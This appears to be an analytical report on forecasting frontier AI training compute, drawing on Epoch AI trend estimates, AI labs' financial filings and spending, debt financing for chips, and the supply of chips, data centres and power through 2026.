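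Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A lab that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore nearly double its recorded compute on the same chips.

### The growth rate

To find the growth rate, Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fits a straight line. It gets most of its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. This means building a new sample of the same size by drawing models at random from the original, allowing repeats, and fitting the line again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the slope depends on which models happen to be in the data.

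| Sample | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest AI models at each release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest AI models, after a slowdown | About 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, and the last is Epoch AI's current headline figure. All are 90% intervals except possibly the third, which the 2024 analysis labels 90% in its text and 80% in its summary. The current trend is based on 42 language models, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

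The difference between 4.2× and 5× a year is within the uncertainty, though it compounds to a factor of 1.4 over 24 months. The two samples also have different histories, since language models began with far less compute than the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Across all notable language models since 2017, compute grew 9.5× a year, but much of that growth was catching up, so that rate would be a poor guide to the future.

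The 4.2× figure depends on excluding two game-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers it to 3.3×. Excluding them but letting the trend line jump as well as bend raises it to 4.8×. In a later table, Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for Google's 2016 translation system GNMT. The 2024 estimate must have been far higher, or AlphaGo Zero would not have distorted the trend. The number of models counted as the frontier hardly affects the result. Growth since 2010 is between 5.2× and 5.4× for any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20.

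Trends for single labs are much less certain. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found growth of 5.3× a year for OpenAI's largest models, but the interval runs from 2.5× to 10.2×. Using only the five main GPT models gives 10.9×, with an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×. The industry trend is a better starting point for forecasting a lab's next run, with adjustments for what is known about that lab's capacity.

Epoch AI also tested its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, to later models. At 4× a year, the largest model would have reached 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and at 5× a year, 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls between these figures, but the rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only the models available in mid-2020, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2× a year for all notable models or 6.9× for the largest. Those rates imply about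 8 × 10²⁴ or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, nearly a ninefold difference.

A forecast depends on its starting point as well as its growth rate. Epoch AI says the trend in training compute among the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, but the record rose only about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2× a year. GPT-3 was well above the trend line because it used almost three times as much compute as the next largest language model then, Google's Meena. The trend line is the right starting point for forecasting a typical frontier model, but a forecast of the next record should start from the last record.

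### What drove the growth

Epoch AI also divided the growth since 2018 among three factors by fitting a separate trend to the number of chips in each run, the length of the run and the speed of each chip. It resampled the models 500 times with replacement to get the intervals. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
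|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The shortfall arises because Epoch AI knows the chip count for some models and only the training time for others. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement.

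Utilisation seems to have improved by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models had utilisation figures. The other results change fairly little with the choice of models. Starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year, and using only the five largest models raises the share of compute growth due to the number of chips to 48%.

The number and speed of the chips together grew 2.4× a year. Training compute would have grown at about that rate if labs had not also lengthened their runs, so anyone forecasting 5× a year needs a reason to expect runs to keep getting longer or hardware to grow much faster.

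### The largest model and the best model

| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1× |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4× |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3× |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6× |
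| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24× |

The compute figures here come from Epoch AI's table of notable models. Epoch AI reports that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. A few models did use far more compute, but they weren't clearly better. For example, Grok 3 used about ten times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two came out a week apart.

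The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from benchmark scores, so either could easily be off by a factor of two. Since that method tends to overestimate the compute of newer models, the compute of the best models may have grown even more slowly than the table suggests. A forecast of the largest run is useful for judging which models will cross a legal threshold, but it can greatly overestimate the compute of the next leading model.

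GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest departure from the trend. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the compute of the one before, so continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain.

Until about September 2024, most labs used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then developed the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. It also took far less extra compute, since with a 100-to-1 split, tripling post-training adds 2% to the total, whereas tripling pre-training almost triples it.

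Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a lab that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

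This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs slower and more expensive experiments, as well as training tasks that take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

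A shortage of chips also made a very large run unattractive. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, leaving too few for customers and experiments. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027.

OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. A forecaster who looked only at the final training runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling back.

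The saving from post-training was also likely to be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and tripling it from there would double the total compute for the run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

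### The missing data for 2026

The newest model in Epoch AI's table of notable models is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025 and trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table has no figure for GPT-5 or any 2026 model, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI continues to add to its database, which it last updated on 24 November 2026 according to its *AI scaling*. But in September 2026, it still listed Grok 4, by then over a year old, as the largest known training run. This matches Costa's finding for closed 2026 models.

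The missing models are unlikely to be a random sample. Outsiders can estimate a run's compute when the developer publishes the model's details or trains it at a well-known site, as xAI does. If the largest runs of 2026 took place across several rented data centres, the known models will make growth look slower than it was. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but nobody outside the labs can check that number without figures for 2026.

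A forecast made now also has to cover the time since the last known record, Grok 4. A two-year forecast from the end of November 2026 ends more than 40 months after Grok 4. Growth of 6× a year gives a result 2.3 times as large as growth of 4× a year over 24 months, but almost four times as large over 40 months.

If the largest training run grew 5× a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of November 2026. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 35% utilisation, a 120-day run of that size would need 1.3 million H100e, or three quarters of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Using 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve the requirement to about 650,000.

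## How much computing capacity a lab can pay for

Training runs can keep growing at their past rate only if labs can pay for the chips. Outsiders can now see more of the labs' finances because Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### Turning money into capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, Epoch AI notes. For a lab that rents, growth over a year is roughly:

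capacity growth = growth in compute spending × growth in price-performance ÷ growth in rents relative to chip prices

Price-performance is the peak FLOP/s that a dollar of chip spending buys. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, adjusted for inflation. The last term is needed because rental prices can rise when chips are scarce, even while the hardware gets cheaper.

OpenAI's growth in 2025 provides a check on the formula. Its compute spending has grown about 3× a year, and 3 × 1.49 gives 4.5× growth in compute, which matches the estimates based on its electrical power. The match is partly luck, because the 3× is a trend over several years and not a measurement for 2025. Over 2024 and 2025 together, the formula gives 20-fold growth and the power data give 17-fold. The lower estimate for 2025, based on spending and rental prices, is 3.2×. If that is right and spending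 tripled, OpenAI's rent per H100e fell by just 6%, so a renter may have to wait for new contracts before it benefits from cheaper chips.

The 1.49× is also an average of very uneven years. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With spending up 3×, capacity would grow 3× in a year without a new chip generation and could grow 6× in a year like the Blackwell transition. A one-year forecast should therefore depend on which chips the lab is about to receive.

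The formula applies differently to a company that buys its chips, such as Google or Meta. Its spending determines how much computing capacity it adds each year, and the chips from earlier years keep running, so its fleet would grow even if its spending stayed flat. The biggest cloud companies had been increasing their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on buildings and equipment, by about 70% a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5×, which matches the growth Epoch AI measured in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter.

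According to Epoch AI, press reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion, and Greg Brockman, its president, gave a figure of $50 billion for 2026 compute spending in testimony. Spending would grow 3.1×, and with the usual gain in price-performance, capacity would grow 4.7×. But compute rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and if OpenAI paid that increase on all its contracts, capacity would grow only 3.6×. Older contracts protect OpenAI from part of the increase, so capacity growth should be between 3.6× and 4.7×. Epoch AI's estimate of about 4×, based on forecasts of power capacity, is in that range.

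Prices kept rising later in the year. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon's cloud division raised its price for reserved blocks of H100 time by 15% between August and October, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour. Labs with multi-year contracts pay far less than these list prices, which mainly reflect the cost of extra capacity at short notice.

### What the labs spend

| Lab and period | Compute spending | Basis |
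|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.43 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.3 billion | IPO filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | IPO filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | press reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | planned, from testimony |

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts fit the 4× rate well. Its spending rose 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 4.1× a year, and its compute costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Even if spending in the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about $29 billion, four times the 2025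 total.

Forecasters can also use the accounts to check the leaks they relied on before. The reported $6.8 billion for Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was 7% below the $7.3 billion total for compute. Leaks about profits are harder to use. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* drew on a report that Anthropic projected a 2025 loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. The revenue figure was nearly exact, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives an operating loss of $8.06 billion. The leaked loss excluded depreciation and some other costs, so adding it to revenue would have underestimated total spending by about $3 billion.

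OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027 and has not published its accounts. The best evidence for 2025 is an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives the main figures as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. That is consistent with a $16 billion cloud bill but does not confirm it, because OpenAI also rents from other companies and may pay Microsoft for more than computing.

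Anthropic's third quarter shows that spending on compute can grow faster than capacity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's costs were for short-term compute, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's total compute bill grew about 1.8× from the second quarter, when it was about $5.6 billion. If short-term compute cost twice as much per unit and Anthropic had used none before, its capacity would have grown only about 1.3×. Forecasters who extrapolate from the third quarter first need to know how much of the bill was for compute at short-term prices.

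### Announced, contracted and spent money

Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025. It has since signed contracts worth many times more but has paid for only a small part of them. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By early November, its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion, according to Rijo. That is more than 20 times its yearly rate of compute spending.

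IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion with a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion. Reuters worked from an earlier confidential prospectus and counted spending over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. MarketWatch added potential spending under contracts with different terms. Because the $518 billion, $807 billion and $895 billion totals cover different spending, they don't show that Anthropic's commitments grew by 73% in five weeks. For OpenAI, Parekh (2026) gives a press-reported total of $750 billion, which can't yet be confirmed from the company's accounts.

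For a near-term forecast, the amount due each year matters more than the total. Tom's Hardware spreads the five largest deals with stated amounts evenly over their terms and gets an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity is running. More than a third of this comes from one contract with SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Without that contract, the average falls to about $66 billion.

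Anthropic's other large contracts, with Amazon and Google, are much firmer. Anthropic can leave them only if the supplier seriously breaches them, and it owes minimum payments regardless of use. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic will pay for this capacity if the suppliers deliver it. A forecast needs a separate probability that Anthropic keeps the SpaceXAI capacity, since SpaceXAI could take it back for its own training.

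### How labs spend more than they earn

Selling shares is the simplest way for a lab to spend more than it earns. Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. By the middle of the year, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

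Anthropic then sold 956 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, while existing shareholders sold another 24 million and kept the proceeds (Anthropic, 2026). When the sale closed, Anthropic announced that the underwriters had also bought the additional 147 million shares on which they had an option. The company therefore raised $91.6 billion before fees. A private placement added $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Together with the money it held in June, Anthropic would have about $249 billion.

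At the third quarter's rate of nearly $40 billion a year, that would cover more than six years of compute. But if spending keeps growing 4× a year, the total reaches $249 billion in about 20 months:

40 × (4ᵗ − 1) ÷ ln 4 = 249, so t ≈ 1.6 years

Even the largest share sale on record would therefore not fund the trend for a full two years without help from revenue.

Some of the equity comes from the companies that sell the compute. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic in turn owes both companies more than $100 billion for cloud computing. Money that Amazon invests and Anthropic spends on Amazon's servers pays for computing, but it isn't evidence that outside investors are willing to fund the lab.

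Renting lets a lab avoid most of the initial cost. A one-gigawatt data centre requires $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily in 2025, it averaged 1.25 GW, so its $16 billion bill was about $13 billion per gigawatt-year. For every extra dollar of annual rent a lab pays, its suppliers must therefore first invest about three dollars. If OpenAI's bill rises by $34 billion in 2026, as planned, its suppliers will need to have invested roughly $100 billion.

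### The financing of Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained financing for its $50 billion plan. Anthropic's annualised revenue was under $9 billion when it announced the plan. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company created only for this deal. That company borrows from investors led by Apollo-managed funds, buys the chips, and repays the debt from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU system deployed, has promised to cover most of the remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

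| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders took on Anthropic's risk directly and charged 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise saves at most that much on the A2 debt, because being repaid first also lowers the rate the A2 lenders charge.

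The buildings have their own financing. At five sites, project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct 1.43 GW of capacity. They rent the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which rents it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with Google's support, the $3.2 billion of debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries an interest rate of 7.75%. Epoch AI thinks lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support.

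Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The case is strong for deals of the size it examined, because a lab with little revenue obtained $50 billion, $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's backing. Since then, lenders have gained more income to lend against. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* shows that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

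It is less clear that this financing method can grow as fast as the labs want. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 GW through 2028. If each gigawatt needed the same backing, Broadcom would have to guarantee up to about $580 billion. Lenders would probably doubt a guarantee that large. Later deals would need more guarantors, or more lenders like those who bought the B debt at 8.5%. The study also covers a deal that succeeded, so it can't show how many others failed to find lenders.

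### Cloud companies' capital expenditure

Cloud companies have paid for most of the hardware that labs rent. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Over the first nine months of 2026, their spending equalled 2.3% of US output.

Estimates of growth in this spending vary. Understanding AI reports an increase of 118% from a year earlier for the five companies. Westenberg reports an increase of 84%, to $208.7 billion, for the same group without Oracle. The two growth rates can't use the same definition of spending, because they imply that all five companies spent less in the third quarter of 2025 than four of them did. Such discrepancies often arise because some counts include equipment on long leases and others include only cash payments.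 Taking both ends of a growth rate from the same series helps avoid mixing definitions.

Until recently, these companies could pay for their data centres from their profits, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capex than their operations bring in. Google had never done so before in its 22 years as a public company. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, had a negative free cash flow of about 92 billion Swedish kronor (roughly $9 billion) in the third quarter. To cover the gap, AI companies including Google, Meta and Oracle sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares during 2026, and several have borrowed heavily.

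### Whether capital will become the limit

In its analysis of frontier labs' compute use, Epoch AI argues that the labs can't sustain their current pace without far more capital. OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the industry's chips for long. If they had 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 35% after two years and around 80% after five. Once they hold most of the chips, they can grow only about as fast as the industry. For compute to grow 4× a year while price-performance improves 1.49× a year, capex would have to rise 2.7× a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7 trillion in 2029. By this reasoning, a hard capital limit is more likely towards the end of the decade than within two years.

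Investors can slow a lab's growth in computing capacity much sooner, because they provide money in stages. The lenders for Anthropic's TPUs are releasing their $34.5 billion in about 16 parts as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. OpenAI's latest funding round raised $11 billion, short of the $30 billion the company had hoped for, according to Understanding AI. A lab's suppliers can also run short of money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that contracted capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers' financing failed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

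Labs have their own reasons to limit how much compute they buy. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called compute the company's biggest business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances. Anthropic has to order capacity 12 to 18 months before it knows how much customers will want.

Economic models that leave out investors' caution can give very different answers. *GATE* calculates how much investment would be best for the economy in the long run and puts it at about $25 trillion, roughly 25 times the AI industry's annualised capex in 2026 and nearly a quarter of world output. That figure may give some indication of how valuable advanced AI would be if it worked as the model assumes, but it is no use for forecasting a lab's budget, because real investors don't know whether the assumptions are true and want to see returns before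 they commit more.

Returns so far have been high enough to sustain investment. Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter was well above its compute bill, and its annualised revenue reached $81 billion in October. Understanding AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that Anthropic's revenue needs to grow only about 2% a month through 2030 to cover its costs. However, revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

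Another year of 4× growth would take Anthropic's compute spending from $40 billion a year to $160 billion by the third quarter of 2027. That is twice its current annualised revenue and over 50% more than the average yearly cost of its five largest contracts. Anthropic has the cash to cover a shortfall of that size for a while, but it would have to sign more contracts for delivery within months, at the high prices it already pays for short-term compute. Spending growth of about 2.6× is easier to justify given its existing contracts. At the usual gain in price-performance, that would still buy almost four times the capacity.

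## How fast chips, data centres and power arrive

A lab with the money to quadruple its computing capacity in a year needs suppliers who can make the chips, build the data centres and connect the power in that time. Chip sales and data centre construction show how fast that capacity is arriving.

### From wafer to working chip

A factory such as TSMC's in Taiwan makes an AI chip's logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, from a silicon wafer. The wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory. Memory makers separately produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. A packaging plant mounts the dies and the memory side by side in one unit. Server makers then build the finished chips into racks, and a data-centre operator installs the racks and connects them to power, cooling and each other.

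The scarcest part determines how many chips the industry can finish. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the bottlenecks in 2025, not logic dies, so extra logic wafers alone would not have produced more AI chips. *Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis article by Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), suggests that memory and logic may become the industry's main constraint in 2027 and 2028, ahead of buildings and power.

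New factories could not relieve a logic shortage that soon. The table shows typical delays, mostly from Epoch AI's article on lead times.

| Step | Typical delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | About 3 years of construction for TSMC's Arizona plant, plus permits |
| Adding machines to an existing factory | About 2 years | 12–18 months for delivery, then installation and ramp-up |
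| Chip order to delivery | About half a year | 6 months for 10,000 A100s at Meta |
| Chip sale to use | Weeks to two quarters | CoreWeave's installation times |
| Finished roof to first operation | About 5 months | Epoch AI's default assumption |
| Start of construction to 1 GW | About 2 years | OpenAI's Abilene site |

These delays overlap, since a builder can order chips during construction, so adding them together would greatly overstate the wait. AI companies can also get more chips without new factories by outbidding the makers of phones and computers for existing capacity. Epoch AI tracks the share of the world's advanced chip-making capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use for AI chips. Raising this share can increase the supply of AI chips quickly, but that growth has to end before the share reaches 100%.

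### Chips sold and chips running

CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. The full lag from Nvidia's recorded sale to chips in use can be longer, because Nvidia may record the sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before the cloud company receives them.

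Estimates of running capacity depend heavily on the lag between a chip's sale and its use. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go into use, only the 16 million sold by the end of September were running by then, and if they take two quarters, only about 12 million were (Epoch AI uses both lags). OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be 11% of the world's operating capacity with a one-quarter lag and 15% with a two-quarter lag.

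The lag affects the growth rate mainly when it changes, because a constant lag delays the whole curve by the same amount. If total chip capacity triples every year and installation becomes three months faster, operating capacity gets a one-time boost of about 30% beyond its normal growth. If chips have to wait an extra three months for unfinished buildings, operating capacity ends up about 24% lower than it would have been. A forecaster who sees operating capacity jump should check whether chip sales jumped too before raising the long-run growth rate.

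### Quarterly sales and the total stock

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales table (January 2026 version) allows a check on the 2023 figure. Nvidia's and Google's chips added 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 a year later, 5.9× as many. The table's totals for the two quarters give a higher ratio, 7.9×, only because Epoch AI counts AMD, Amazon and Huawei from 2024 onwards.

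Estimates of chip numbers are more precise for some companies than others. For Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2024, the 90% interval runs from 580,000 to 797,000 chips, about a sixth either way. For Google's TPU v6e, it runs from 118,000 to 242,000, about a third either way. Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI infers their number from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's main partner in making them, and from estimates of Broadcom's costs and profit margin.

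Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recognised any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Unit sales can be misleading when one generation replaces another. In the last quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold 14% fewer H100s and H200s than in the quarter before, but it also sold 201,000 of the new B200s, each with more than twice an H100's peak speed.

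The 2.5× describes new capacity, whereas the labs draw on all the chips that are running. The growth of this total stock over a year is:

growth of the stock = 1 + sales during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year

The stock of chips sold tripled in 2025, so it must have grown by 13.3 million H100e, from about 6.7 million to 20 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, a 2.7× increase. If sales grow 2.5× again the next year, they add 83 million and bring the stock to about 137 million, a 2.6× increase. As long as sales keep growing at this rate, the stock's growth rate gradually falls towards 2.5×.

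Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3× a year for total capacity covers the period since 2022. That period includes the 2023 boom, so the figure is too high for a forecast that starts now.

If sales in 2027 only matched those of 2026, the stock would still grow 1.6×. Retiring old chips would hardly change that in the near term, since about 90% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 was less than two years old.

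### Google's chips

TPU shipments have recently grown faster than total AI chip shipments. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more computing capacity than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025, and probably a little over a fifth of all the AI computing capacity sold in the quarter.

Epoch AI's sales table lists 559,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2024, together worth 183,000 H100e. Over two years, the number of chips rose by 43% while their combined computing power rose 11-fold, or 3.3× a year. Almost two thirds of the 2024 chips were small TPU v5es, each worth only a fifth of an H100. Much of the growth was a one-time gain from replacing them with far more powerful chips.

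The computing power shipped also doubled from the second quarter to the third. One quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, since doubling every quarter would mean 16× growth a year.

CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping Google's next chip, the TPU 8i. Broadcom's chief executive called it at least comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin, though he has an interest in saying so. Google now makes separate chips for training and inference, and the 8i is for inference, so counting it in full would overstate the capacity available for pre-training.

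Packaging orders can give early notice of chip supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, the chip designer MediaTek first booked TSMC packaging for 20,000 TPU wafers, which could rise to 150,000 by 2027. Several labs want the resulting chips. Anthropic has 1 GW of TPU capacity arriving in 2026 and has committed to another 3.5 GW starting in 2027. Meta may rent 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if its tests go well.

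Chips are improving faster at inference than at arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit computing capacity. A forecast of training FLOP should use the 2.6× figure, though the faster growth in inference capacity may free some chips for training.

### Data centres and their power

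The largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI (2025) had already found that even gigawatt-scale sites can take two years or less.

Epoch AI measures build time from when land clearing becomes visible, or a permit shows that work has begun, until facility power reaches 1 GW. It usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, but if cooling and power equipment are late, it waits for evidence of them. By this rule, a building without a roof at the end of November 2026 is unlikely to run any chips before the end of April 2027.

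Large sites open one building at a time. At Abilene, OpenAI had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. A forecast based only on the completion date would miss more than a year of growing capacity.

Supplying power to a data centre can take longer than building it. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to construct. Epoch AI assumes two to three years for AI projects because it expects strong demand to remove some of the usual obstacles. This may be optimistic for builders who have to wait for grid power. Some shorten the wait by reopening closed plants or generating power on site.

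The capacity of the largest single data centre has risen from 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to about 1.1 million in July 2026, when Colossus 2 became the largest. Epoch AI estimates from ten observations that this record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3× a year. When it randomly varied the sizes and dates to reflect their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. It expects its dates for record-setting sites to be accurate to within three months 80% of the time, and its other dates to within six. At 3.3× a year, a three-month error in the date corresponds to a 1.35× error in capacity, and a six-month error to 1.8×.

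The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or 2.3× a year. Computing capacity at the record sites has grown 3.3× a year, so capacity per watt has risen about 1.4× a year, and an H100e needs roughly 30% less power each year.

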